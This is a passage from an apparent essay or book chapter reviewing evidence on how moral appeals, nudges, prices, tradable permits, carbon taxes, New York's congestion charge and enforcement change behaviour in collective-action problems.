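The model shows that selection could degrade research, but not that it has. For evidence, Smaldino and McElreath looked at statistical power, a study's chance of detecting a real effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a widely cited call for higher power in 1962, and others repeated it for decades. Yet in 44 reviews of research published from 1960 to 2011, the average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24 percent, with no sign of improvement. The appeals evidently achieved little, but selection is only one possible reason. Researchers may have misunderstood the statistics, or knowingly chosen small studies because they cost less, and Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the data cannot show how much each contributed. *Open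 science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) proposes, among other remedies, awarding grants partly by lot, which would weaken the link between publishing a lot and getting funded.

### A voluntary code without penalties

Competitors sometimes try to escape this pressure by promising to restrain themselves together. The American chemical industry did this in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no pollution targets, companies assessed their own progress, and the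 association had not expelled any company for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

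The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster, and in their main comparison members improved more slowly. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This second test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the programme's benefits may have spread to non-members, or other pressures may have driven the improvement.

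These results are better evidence of free riding than of selection. A polluter could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to clean up, and Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry. King and Lenox did not measure whether members that cleaned up lost business to those that did not.

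They contrasted the chemical companies with American nuclear power operators, whose joint safety programme one detailed study judged highly successful. The nuclear industry's association twice passed its findings about a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. There were also fewer nuclear operators, and they competed less because of regulation. Chemical companies would have found it hard to punish each other as harshly, since antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose for breaking a joint agreement. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outside inspectors. Responsible Care had no third-party certification until 2002.

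### Competition and individual conduct

Competition might also make people behave worse while they compete, even if it drives no one out. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results, perhaps because each research team used a different set-up. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited teams to propose their own experiments and ran 45 of them at once. They randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to one of the experiments, and to a version with or without competition.

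In one experiment, participants solved puzzles for five minutes and earned £0.10 for each correct answer they reported, so they could gain by lying. In the competitive version, they also won £0.70 if they reported more correct answers than a randomly chosen rival. In another experiment, participants competed for a £10 prize in a dull computer task and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

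Pooled across all 45 experiments, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027), less than half the size of the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person in the competitive version behaved better than about 47 percent of people in the version without competition, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. When Huber and colleagues allowed for four experiments in which unequal numbers of people had dropped out of the two versions, the estimate shrank to −0.066.

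Results varied widely between experiments. Seven gave at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behaviour, two gave such evidence that it improved behaviour, and 36 gave neither. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten such experiments.

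In 26 of the experiments, a participant's moral choice affected her chance of winning. Shleifer's argument suggests that competition should do more harm in these, because good conduct puts people at a disadvantage. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these experiments and the other 19, but had limited statistical power to detect one.

The participants played against strangers for small sums, and losing did not force anyone to close a business or leave a profession. The small average effect is therefore evidence against the idea that competition quickly corrupts most people, but we can learn little from it about selection, which could remove restrained firms from a market even if competition had no effect on anyone's character. To measure selection, researchers would need to follow competing firms for years and record which ones restrained themselves and which survived.

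## What appeals, information and nudges achieve in field trials

Moral appeals should have a better chance with households than with competing firms, because households don't lose customers when they save electricity. Researchers can test an appeal by choosing at random who receives it, then comparing recipients' meter readings or tax payments with everyone else's. The difference shows how much the appeal changed what people would have done anyway, which nobody could measure after the governors' requests in California or the prime minister's in India.

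### Requests and prices near Kyoto

Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018), in *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, tested appeals and prices in the same trial. In 2012 they randomly divided 691 households near Kyoto into three groups. They asked 154 households to save power at certain times, charged 384 a higher price at those times, and used 153 as a control group. Meters recorded each household's use every half hour.

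When forecasters expected a summer weekday to be hotter than 31°C, the researchers sent text messages at 4 pm the day before. They asked households in the request group to use less electricity between 1 and 4 pm the next day. They told households in the price group that a kilowatt-hour would cost 65, 85 or 105 cents in those hours, instead of about 25. They did this on 15 summer days and, after a pause of about three months, on 21 cold winter days, when the messages concerned the evening. The table shows how much less electricity each group used in the target hours than the comparison group.

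| Treatment days in the season | Request, summer | Price, summer | Request, winter | Price, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 16.9% |
| 4–6 | 3.2% | 18.0% | 2.3% | 18.5% |
| 7–9 | 0.5% | 16.0% | −0.3% | 14.8% |
| 10–12 | 1.5% | 14.3% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| 13–15 | 0.3% | 11.9% | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| 16–18 | | | 1.6% | 15.6% |
| 19–21 | | | 1.1% | 15.5% |

The requests saved 8 percent over the first three days and had no detectable effect after that. The pause restored the response in full, but it faded just as fast. A small effect may have persisted undetected, because a group of 154 households is too small to reveal one. For the last three winter days, the results are compatible with anything from a 7 percent saving to a 5 percent increase.

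High prices cut peak use by 14 percent at the lowest of the three prices and 17 percent at the highest. Most of the response came from the first 40-cent increase, and another 40 cents added less than 3 percentage points. The effect weakened slightly at the end of the summer, perhaps because the last hot days fell in September, when Japanese households use less air conditioning and so have less to switch off. In the three months after each season's messages stopped, the price group still used about 8 percent less than the comparison group at the same hours, while the request group used no less. Both groups had bought efficient air conditioners at similar rates, but in a survey the price group was more likely to report running appliances economically. Ito and colleagues conclude that the prices had changed people's habits.

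Ito and colleagues describe the decline near Kyoto as habituation, the tendency of people and animals to respond less to a repeated signal. In laboratory games, appeals lose their effect partly because players see others giving less than they expected. That can hardly explain the decline near Kyoto, where the messages contained nothing about what other households did.

The price messages also included a request to use less electricity, so the trial compared a request with a request plus a price. This probably made little difference after the first few days, when the request alone had little effect. A more serious limitation is that the participants were volunteers. The researchers wrote to 40,710 households and offered each participant 24,000 yen, about $240, plus a free meter and display. Only 691 suitable households took part. Their incomes and electricity use were similar to those of a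 random sample of their neighbours, but people who want to watch their own meter may respond more than others to requests, prices or both.

### Letters to taxpayers

Saving power for three hours makes a household slightly less comfortable, whereas declaring all of its income can cost it a lot of money. In the mid-1990s, Minnesota's tax authority sent thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers one of two letters before they filed their returns. One letter described the public services that taxes pay for, and the other pointed out that most people file honestly. Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod analysed the returns in 2001 and found little or no evidence that either letter improved compliance.

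Gerlinde Fellner, Rupert Sausgruber and Christian Traxler reported a similar trial in 2013, with Austrian households suspected of evading the television licence fee. Households that received any letter were much more likely to start paying. A warning that inspectors would probably catch evaders made the letter more effective, but an appeal to fairness did not, and neither, on average, did information about how many others paid.

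Messages about what other people do have worked better with taxpayers who are merely late. In a British trial that Michael Hallsworth and colleagues published in 2017, the tax authority added a sentence to its reminder saying that nine in ten people paid on time and that the recipient was in the small minority who had not. This raised the share who paid over the following weeks by about 5 percentage points. These people had already declared what they owed, and the authority could charge them interest and eventually force them to pay. Complying therefore only meant paying sooner, whereas people who received the Minnesota letters would have had to give up money they might well have kept.

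### Nudges on a large scale

More than 200 government teams worldwide now use behavioural science to improve letters, forms and reminders. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) uses the complete records of two of these "nudge units" in the United States, one working with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. Its main analysis covers 126 randomised trials with more than 23 million people. In a typical trial, an agency sent some people its usual letter or email and sent others a simpler or more personal version, or one that mentioned what other people do. For example, one letter encouraged members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a retirement savings plan, and a city's postcard urged owners to repair their homes to meet the building code.

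Without a nudge, 17.2 percent of people did what the agency wanted. The nudges raised this by 1.4 percentage points on average. In 26 academic journal papers, with about half a million participants, the average nudge raised the rate by 8.7 points, from 26.0 percent.

Much of the difference comes from which results get published. The typical published nudge reached only 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in the nudge units' trials. A study that small has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is at least 6.3 points, and its estimate must reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points would reach that level only by luck. If journals published only significant results, every published estimate for such a nudge would be at least three times the true effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers wrote up and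 published studies without a significant result only about a tenth as often as studies with one. In the final version of their paper (2022), they attribute about 70 percent of the gap to this selection. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, because the academic studies used more face-to-face contact and more often changed how choices were laid out.

Experts overestimated the nudge units' average effect. The median forecast was 4 percentage points, although people who designed nudges for a living came close, with a median of just under 2.

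An agency that adds a nudge to a million letters can expect about 14,000 more people to act. The nudge is well worth using because it adds almost no cost, but about 81 in every 100 recipients still don't act. DellaVigna and Linos left out trials that paid people or changed a default, so their average mostly reflects the effect of better-written messages. Many of those messages, like the one about retirement savings, asked people to do something for their own benefit, so the average can't be read as the effect of moral appeals.

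### Green electricity as the default

Defaults can have far larger and longer-lasting effects than messages. Two Swiss electricity suppliers made a renewable tariff the default but let customers switch to a slightly cheaper conventional one. Ulf Liebe, Jennifer Gewinner and Andreas Diekmann reported in 2021 that about 80 percent of households and businesses stayed with the renewable tariff and the effect lasted for at least four years.

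Switching Swiss customers away from the conventional tariff could save little carbon, however, because Swiss power stations run mostly on water and nuclear energy, which emit very little. A change of tariff also doesn't change which power stations run. If dams produce 60 percent of a region's electricity and a new default raises the share of customers on the green tariff from 5 to 60 percent, the supplier can serve all the new green customers with water power it was already selling to others. Anyone counting contracts would record a gain of 55 percentage points, but emissions would stay the same. Emissions would fall only if the demand for green tariffs, or the extra money customers paid for them, led someone to build renewable plants that would not otherwise exist.

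This problem affects most trials of nudges, because researchers measure what they can observe for each person, such as a signature, a payment or a choice of tariff. Trials that randomise letters or defaults seldom show how much these acts help to solve the problem the nudge was meant to address.

### Ranking the methods

In their 2024 review, *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa tried to rank interventions across all kinds of behaviour. They combined meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, and grouped interventions by what they are meant to change. Some interventions target individual factors, such as knowledge or habits. Others target what the review calls social-structural factors, such as incentives or access, which means making an act easier by supplying money,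 transport or other help.

The review gives each effect as an odds ratio. If 30 percent of people would have acted anyway, the odds of acting are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying that by an odds ratio of 4.89 gives 2.10, which means 68 percent now act. The right-hand column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for a selection of targets.

| Target of the intervention | Type | Average odds ratio | Share who act, if 30% would have anyway |
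|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | individual | 1.11 | 32% |
| Beliefs | individual | 1.43 | 38% |
| Habits | individual | 2.65 | 53% |
| Legal and administrative sanctions | social-structural | 0.80 | 26% |
| Belief that others approve of the act | social-structural | 1.53 | 40% |
| Belief that others do it | social-structural | 2.20 | 49% |
| Material incentives | social-structural | 2.47 | 51% |
| Social support | social-structural | 2.53 | 52% |
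| Access | social-structural | 4.89 | 68% |

The ranking partly supports those who prefer structural measures to persuasion, since access has the largest effect and education has almost none. The other results support them less. Legal sanctions have the smallest effect of the structural targets, smaller even than that of education. Albarracín and colleagues classify the effect of incentives as small, although it is only 0.01 short of medium, and training people's habits had a slightly larger effect.

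The review's categories are part of the explanation. It lists pollution taxes as an example of legal sanctions but counts alcohol taxes as a way of reducing access, though both are incentives because they change what an act costs. Alcohol taxes have one of the largest effects it reports, with an odds ratio of 5.92. The review also counts defaults on organ donation forms, which are nudges, as access. It classes a message telling people that others approve of an act as social-structural, although such a message is close to a moral appeal and doesn't change what the act costs. So the high figure for access includes price changes and nudges as well as easier access in the ordinary sense, and the figure for incentives leaves out some of the strongest incentives.

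The averages also mix different behaviours. Payments had little effect on vaccination against COVID-19, a small effect on energy use and a medium effect on drug and alcohol use. An average of the three depends on how many studies there are of each and on how much the researchers paid. The ranking of two methods tested on different behaviours can therefore change even if neither method becomes more effective. Ito and colleagues avoided this problem by testing requests and prices on the same behaviour, in the same area and on the same days, and found that prices clearly had the larger effect. Albarracín and colleagues want more trials that test several targets at once, for the same reason.

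The effects of sanctions are especially hard to average. Taken literally, an odds ratio of 0.80 means that people were less likely to do the right thing when threatened with a penalty. Albarracín and colleagues treat this as a negligible effect, and suggest that people sometimes resist rules that threaten their freedom. But they also report small to medium effects for programmes that deter crime, and note that vaccine mandates worked in many places during the pandemic. Randomised trials rarely test the strictest rules, because a national law leaves no untreated comparison group. The review excluded meta-analyses only for extreme publication bias, so some of its other figures may be too high for the reasons DellaVigna and Linos found.

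Education and general persuasion did poorly in almost every kind of study, but the ranking shows that structural measures do not always work better than attempts to influence individuals. A weak penalty that annoys people may do less than a good training course. Albarracín and colleagues recommend removing whatever stops people from acting, which may be the price, the distance to a clinic or a skill they never learned.

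### When appeals work

California's electricity demand reached a record on 6 September 2022, the seventh day of a severe heatwave. The grid operator had appealed for voluntary savings every afternoon since 31 August, mostly through social media, its website and messages to subscribers. At 5:48 pm, when rolling blackouts were the next step, the state sent an emergency alert to about 27 million mobile phones, asking people to turn off anything they didn't need until 9 pm. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *California consumers respond to appeals for electricity conservation during heat wave* (2022), demand fell more than 2,100 megawatts below the forecast within five minutes. That was about 4 percent of the day's peak, and the state avoided rolling blackouts.

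The text was not the only reason. The Public Advocates Office (2022), which represents customers before the state's utility regulator, also credited batteries installed since 2020 and thought the role of voluntary savings needed more study. At the same time, other programmes were paying customers to use less electricity.

Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025), in *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies*, separated some of these influences using smart thermostats in about 8,500 Californian homes and 3,700 in neighbouring states. In homes that received only appeals, people set their thermostats about 0.1°F higher in response to the routine appeals on the first two days, but the effect had gone by the third. A holiday weekend may have contributed to the decline, but the pattern resembles the one near Kyoto. After the phone alert, people set their thermostats about 0.4°F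 higher, and the effect had grown to about 0.5°F when the emergency ended three days later.

Other households were in programmes that paid them to let a company adjust their thermostats automatically. Before the alert, each automatic adjustment raised the setting by a further 0.4°F on average, because many people overrode it. After the alert, fewer people did so and the average increase was 1.1°F, so the appeal made this structural measure about three times as effective.

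Each automated home saved far more, but only about 5 percent of Californian homes with air conditioning had joined. Anderson and colleagues estimate that households saved up to 1,300 megawatts after the alert, about a tenth of it in automated homes. The total is uncertain because, in homes that received only appeals, the fall in air conditioners' running time over the whole peak period was too small and variable to distinguish from zero.

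The alert had several advantages over a drought appeal. The request lasted about three hours. Almost everyone received it at the same moment and could tell that others had too, which may have strengthened the expectation that neighbours would help. A cut of a few percent was also enough to keep demand on the grid below supply, whereas a 4 percent cut would fall far short of a government's goal of halving carbon emissions.

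The act also took little effort. In the four-player game, a player contributes only if she values the others' tokens at more than half of her own. If each token she contributed left her 0.12 worse off instead of 0.6, valuing theirs at more than a tenth of her own would be enough. Many people who would not give up much for strangers will turn off a dishwasher for an evening. But the state can't rely on such a message often. The head of the grid operator called it "a tool of absolute last resort" in the Los Angeles Times' *A text asked millions of Californians to save energy* (2022). The routine appeals had lost their effect in three days.

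People also change their behaviour voluntarily on a very large scale when the change serves their own interest. In the spring of 2020, American governments asked or ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used mobile phone locations to count visits to 2.25 million shops, restaurants and other businesses, and found that visits fell by 60 percent between the start of March and the middle of April.

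Goolsbee and Syverson found that legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits to businesses. They compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, in neighbouring Iowa, were not. Visits collapsed on both sides of such borders. A simpler analysis would suggest that the orders cut visits by about half, because governments issued them when infections were rising, and infections frightened people whether or not there was an order.

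Fear of infection seems to explain most of the rest of the fall in visits. Visits began to fall before most of the orders took effect, and fell further where more people had died. They also fell more at large, busy shops than at small, quiet ones in the same line of business. When some places lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5 percent.

The comparison may understate what governments achieved. An order in Illinois could also have alarmed people in Iowa, and comparing the two sides of the border would miss any effect they shared. The orders also shifted customers from restaurants and bars to food shops.

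Even so, a very large voluntary change took place with little help from the law. Moral appeals shouldn't get most of the credit, because staying at home protected the person who did it. Phone records can't show how many people also stayed in for the sake of others. A healthy young person who considered only her own low risk would have gone out more than was good for everyone else, and a government would have needed a moral appeal or an order to get people like her to stay at home more.

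## How prices, limits and enforcement change behaviour

A charge can make people take account of the harm they do to others without making them care about it more. In the four-player game, a charge above 0.6 per kept token makes contributing every player's best choice.

### A charge equal to the harm

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing activities that harm other people. In its modern form, the tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. In the game, the tax would be 1.2 per kept token, which is the other three players' combined loss and twice the charge needed to stop a selfish player from keeping tokens. The extra 0.6 makes no difference if everyone values a kept token at exactly 1, but it matters when people's needs differ.

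Suppose one player has a debt to pay, so a kept token is worth 1.5 to her. The group would still do better if she contributed it, because a contributed token produces 1.6. With a charge of 0.7, she keeps the token, because keeping it leaves her 0.8 and contributing it brings her only 0.4. With a charge of 1.2, keeping it leaves her 0.3, so she contributes. Another player needs money so badly that a kept token is worth 1.8 to her. She keeps her tokens and pays the charge of 1.2, since the remaining 0.6 is still more than 0.4. This is also the better result for the group, because 1.8 exceeds 1.6. The charge she pays isn't a loss to the group if the authority spends it on something useful. The authority doesn't have to know who has debts, but it does have to know the size of the harm, which can be difficult.

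The same reasoning explains why a pollution tax reduces emissions most where reducing them is cheapest. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and each tonne does $40 of harm. Factory A can cut its first tonne for $1, and each further tonne costs $1 more, so the fortieth costs $40. Factory B has older equipment. Its first tonne costs $4 to cut and each further tonne costs $4 more, so its tenth already costs $40. If the government taxes emissions at $40 a tonne, each factory cuts until cutting another tonne would cost more than the tax, so A cuts 40 tonnes and B cuts 10.

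| Policy | A cuts | B cuts | Cost to A of cutting | Cost to B of cutting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each must cut 25 tonnes | 25 | 25 | $312 | $1,250 | $1,562 |
| Tax of $40 a tonne | 40 | 10 | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 150 tradable permits | 40 | 10 | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |

A rule that each factory must cut 25 tonnes removes the same 50 tonnes but costs over 50% more. B spends $100 on its last tonne, while A could have cut another tonne for about $25. A regulator who knew both factories' costs could set a separate target for each, but factories have a strong incentive to exaggerate their costs.

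Tradable permits also produce the cheaper result. The government gives out permits for 150 tonnes, say 75 to each factory, and lets them trade. A cuts 40 tonnes, needs only 60 permits, and sells 15 to B at $40 each. After the sale, A's net cost is $200 and B's is $800, both lower than under the equal rule. Under the tax, the factories would also owe the government a combined $6,000 for the 150 tonnes they still emit, which helps to explain why polluters who must accept some policy often lobby for free permits.

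### Taxes, tradable limits and fixed standards

A tax and a permit scheme produce the same result only when the government knows what cutting will cost. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government doesn't know this. Suppose cutting costs both factories twice as much as expected. Under the $40 tax, they cut a total of 25 tonnes instead of 50. Under the permit scheme, they still cut 50 tonnes, but the permit price rises to $80.

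If every tonne does $40 of harm, the permit scheme now makes the factories spend up to $80 to prevent $40 of damage, so the tax is the better policy. But if the fish in a river die once emissions pass 150 tonnes, the limit is worth the extra cost, because the tax would let the fish die. Carbon dioxide resembles the first case, because the damage depends on the amount built up in the atmosphere over many decades, and one year of high emissions adds little to it. Many economists prefer a carbon tax for that reason. Governments can also combine the two policies by setting a minimum and a maximum price for permits.

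Fixed standards cost more in the example, but they sometimes work better than either alternative. After trading, Factory B emits 90 tonnes instead of 75, which is bad for its neighbours unless the pollutant spreads evenly over the region. Standards can also be much easier to enforce. An inspector can check that a car has a catalytic converter, whereas taxing each driver for exhaust emissions would require a meter on every car. Prices also work badly when the person who chooses the equipment doesn't pay to run it, as when a landlord buys the boiler and the tenants pay for the gas. If a substance is so harmful that almost no use of it is worth the damage, as with lead in petrol, a ban is simpler than working out the right tax.

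### How much have carbon prices cut emissions?

Governments had 73 carbon taxes and trading schemes in place in 2023. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 schemes, including one that Australia had already abolished. Most of the studies estimated what emissions would have been without a carbon price by comparing firms, regions or countries that faced the price with similar ones that did not.

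Introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4 percent on average. At least 17 of the schemes produced statistically significant reductions, ranging from 5 to 21 percent. Journals seem to have favoured significant results here, as they did with nudges. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues used only estimates with adequate statistical power, the average fell to 6.8 percent and the range to between 4 and 15 percent.

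Schemes with higher prices did not achieve larger cuts.

| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Estimated cut, before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations in the northeastern United States | $3 | 21% |
| Eight regional pilots in China | under $8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% |
| European Union trading scheme | $20 | 7.3% |

This result is consistent with Pigou's theory, which predicts only that a given country will cut emissions more at a higher price. A low price can reduce emissions a lot where cutting them is cheap, as Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues think it was in China. In the American scheme, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the price took effect at about the same time as cheap shale gas became available, which gave power stations an easy alternative to coal. Comparing the effects of different prices within each country would test the theory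 better, but only 9 percent of the variation in the data came from price changes within schemes. Studies of fuel prices provide some of the missing evidence. In meta-analyses of these studies, a 1 percent rise in the price of a fuel reduces its use by between 0.31 and 0.85 percent in the long run.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research announced the review under the headline *Carbon pricing works*. Two years later, *The Power of Carbon Pricing* (Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) argued that the evidence was too weak to support that headline. The review's main analysis had removed studies with a risk of bias and, separately, estimates with low power. Removing both at once leaves 13 effective schemes.

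Piseddu and colleagues then questioned how the review had judged statistical power, which depends on the true size of the effect. The review had assumed an effect of 10.4 percent for every scheme. When they instead used the average estimate for each scheme, only 91 of the 483 estimates passed both tests. Those estimates covered nine schemes, the eight Chinese pilots and the American one. Because the data pool the eight pilots into a single result, there are effectively only two findings.

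Half of the schemes' prices were below about $12 a tonne. Recessions, fuel prices and other climate policies can easily hide the effect of such a small charge. If the true effect were 5.2 percent, only 14 percent of the estimates would come from analyses with a good chance of detecting it. Piseddu and colleagues stress that, because of the same noise, the estimates can't show that carbon pricing doesn't work either.

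Their strict test also tends to discard schemes whose effects are modest but real, because a scheme with a large estimated effect passes the power test more easily. Existing studies could show an effect for the nine schemes that passed, while the other twelve may or may not have had one. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues had apparently not published a reply by early December 2026.

The estimates mostly concern the early years of low prices. Fewer than ten studies cover schemes that averaged more than $30 a tonne, and the review found signs that cuts grow larger with time. It is less clear whether prices have led firms to invest in new technology. A 2021 review by Johan Lilliestam, Anthony Patt and Germán Bersalli found weak effects or none. Jeroen van den Bergh and Ivan Savin called it unfair and incomplete, and Lilliestam, Patt and Bersalli defended it in *On the quality of emission reductions*.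 If they are right, carbon prices have mostly led firms to run existing equipment differently, which would not be enough to eliminate emissions.

### New York's congestion charge

A driver who joins a traffic jam delays everyone behind her, but she doesn't consider that delay when deciding whether to drive. Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times, and a quarter of that at night. Passengers in taxis and app-booked cars pay a smaller charge on each trip. The toll only roughly follows Pigou's idea, because a driver who parks at once pays the same $9 as one who circles the streets all day.

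The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which collects the toll, counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year than it would have expected from earlier years, a fall of 11 percent (MTA, *ICYMI*, 2026). SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of the authority's camera records, found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were a further 3.4 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. Cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, while taxis and app-booked cars, which now make up more than a third of entries, rose by 2 percent. Petrol was much more expensive in 2026 because of the Iran war, so the toll may not explain all of the further fall.

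Traffic does not always speed up when fewer vehicles enter an area. SparkyData points out that entries to this part of Manhattan have fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet yellow taxis became slower during the 2010s. Speed measurements since the toll began are inconsistent. The MTA reports that weekday traffic in the zone moved 4 percent faster in 2025 than in 2024, while the city's measure of yellow taxi speeds has dropped to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in the public records.

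Neither figure measures how fast traffic would have moved without the toll. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) estimates this using Google Maps data from New York and other large American cities. It uses the cities whose traffic had followed a similar pattern to New York's before the toll to predict those speeds. An earlier version, which NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program* summarises, compared New York with Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore.

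Traffic in the zone moved 11 percent faster than the prediction. If this figure and the MTA's 4 percent measured the same thing, speeds would have fallen by about 6 percent without the toll. The measures aren't identical, but the calculation shows how a before-and-after figure can understate a policy's effect when conditions are getting worse anyway.

The gain was 15 percent in the first four months and about 10 percent after that. Cook and colleagues think some drivers came back once they noticed how quickly traffic was moving. Returning drivers limit the benefit but can't remove all of it, because they still have to pay. Prices near Kyoto also kept most of their effect, while the requests there lost theirs within days.

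Cook and colleagues found little sign that the toll had pushed traffic into other neighbourhoods. Trips to the zone were 3.7 percent faster, and trips that stayed outside it were between 0.4 and 1.9 percent faster, since drivers heading for Manhattan also use roads elsewhere. Trips without a toll are so much more common that their small time savings add up to most of the benefit to drivers.

The evidence that the toll made the air cleaner is weaker. The MTA quoted a Cornell University study that found a 22 percent fall in fine particles in the zone. But the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) compared air in the zone with air beside a busy road in Queens, where planners expected the toll to make no difference, and found no significant effect. Cook and colleagues found none either. Traffic produces only about 14 percent of the city's fine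 particles, so cutting it by a tenth should remove between 1 and 2 percent of them, and even a ban on all vehicles would be unlikely to remove 22 percent.

### The chance of being caught

Cameras photograph every car that enters the zone, so a driver can expect a bill. Most rules are harder to enforce, and someone who thinks of breaking one can hope to get away with it. The basic theory of deterrence, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, treats this as a gamble. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, complies when

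chance of being caught × fine > gain from breaking the rule.

If a person gains 100 by cheating and the authorities catch 2 percent of cheats, a fine of 1,000 costs her only 20 on average. The fine would have to exceed 5,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the authorities caught 10 percent of cheats, a fine just above 1,000 would be enough.

Fines are limited by what people can pay. The fine in the four-player game worked because the authority could see every kept token. If the authority caught only 2 percent of the players who kept tokens, the fine would have to exceed 30 per token, or 600 for keeping all 20. But a player can earn at most 44 in a round. For a player who can't pay 600, that fine is no more of a deterrent than a fine of 44, so the authority would have to catch more people or punish them in some other way.

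According to the formula, doubling the punishment deters as much as doubling the chance of being caught. For people who dislike risk, Becker's theory implies that the punishment should matter more than the chance of being caught. Evidence on crime mostly contradicts this. The psychologist Tyler (2024) concludes from the literature that the likelihood of punishment has the largest effect, followed by its speed and then its severity.

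In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin singles out five convincing studies of the threat of prison, three of which found no clear effect. Richmond, Virginia, made sentences for gun crimes much longer without noticeably reducing killings. In Florida, punishment becomes far harsher at eighteen, but young people's offending barely changed at that age. In a national survey, young men who reached adulthood under their state's law put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher on average, but reported about as much crime as before.

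The other two studies did find an effect. In California, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Police arrested them about 20 percent less often than similar people who had narrowly avoided the second conviction, but the prison terms probably cost much more than the prevented crimes would have. In the fifth study, a randomised trial, researchers tested ways to make people pay overdue court fines, and the threat of a short, almost certain jail stay worked very well. So punishment has to be somewhat severe to deter people, but Nagin infers that making a long sentence longer deters little additional crime.

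Nagin also makes the usual rule about certainty more precise. He argues that people are deterred by the chance that the police will catch them, rather than the chance of prison once a court has convicted them. The Florida teenagers faced a higher chance of prison if convicted, and this had little effect. Someone who is arrested can lose a job and the respect of family and friends, whatever the court later decides. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found support for this in Buenos Aires. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre there in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. Car thefts fell by about three-quarters on the blocks with a guard, but not on blocks a short walk away, where the penalty for theft was the same.

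These findings come from research on crime, where many offenders are young and act on impulse. A company that calculates the cost of breaking a pollution rule may behave more as Becker's formula predicts, and a large fine could influence it more. The formula also depends on the risk people believe they face, which may differ from the actual risk. According to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, even draconian punishment deters poorly if offenders think they are unlikely to be caught. This may help explain why legal sanctions ranked so low in the comparison by Albarracín and colleagues, which averages over rules that are enforced very differently.

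### When someone else reports your income

Tax authorities can audit only a small share of taxpayers, and in most countries the fine for evasion is far less than fifty times the tax. Even so, evasion is less common than the deterrence formula alone would predict. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in Denmark designed to find out why.

The Danish tax authority chose a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the others. The auditors' corrections showed how much income people had failed to declare. The authority already knew about some of that income because employers, banks and others had reported it. For the rest, such as profits from self-employment, the authority relied on the person's own tax return.

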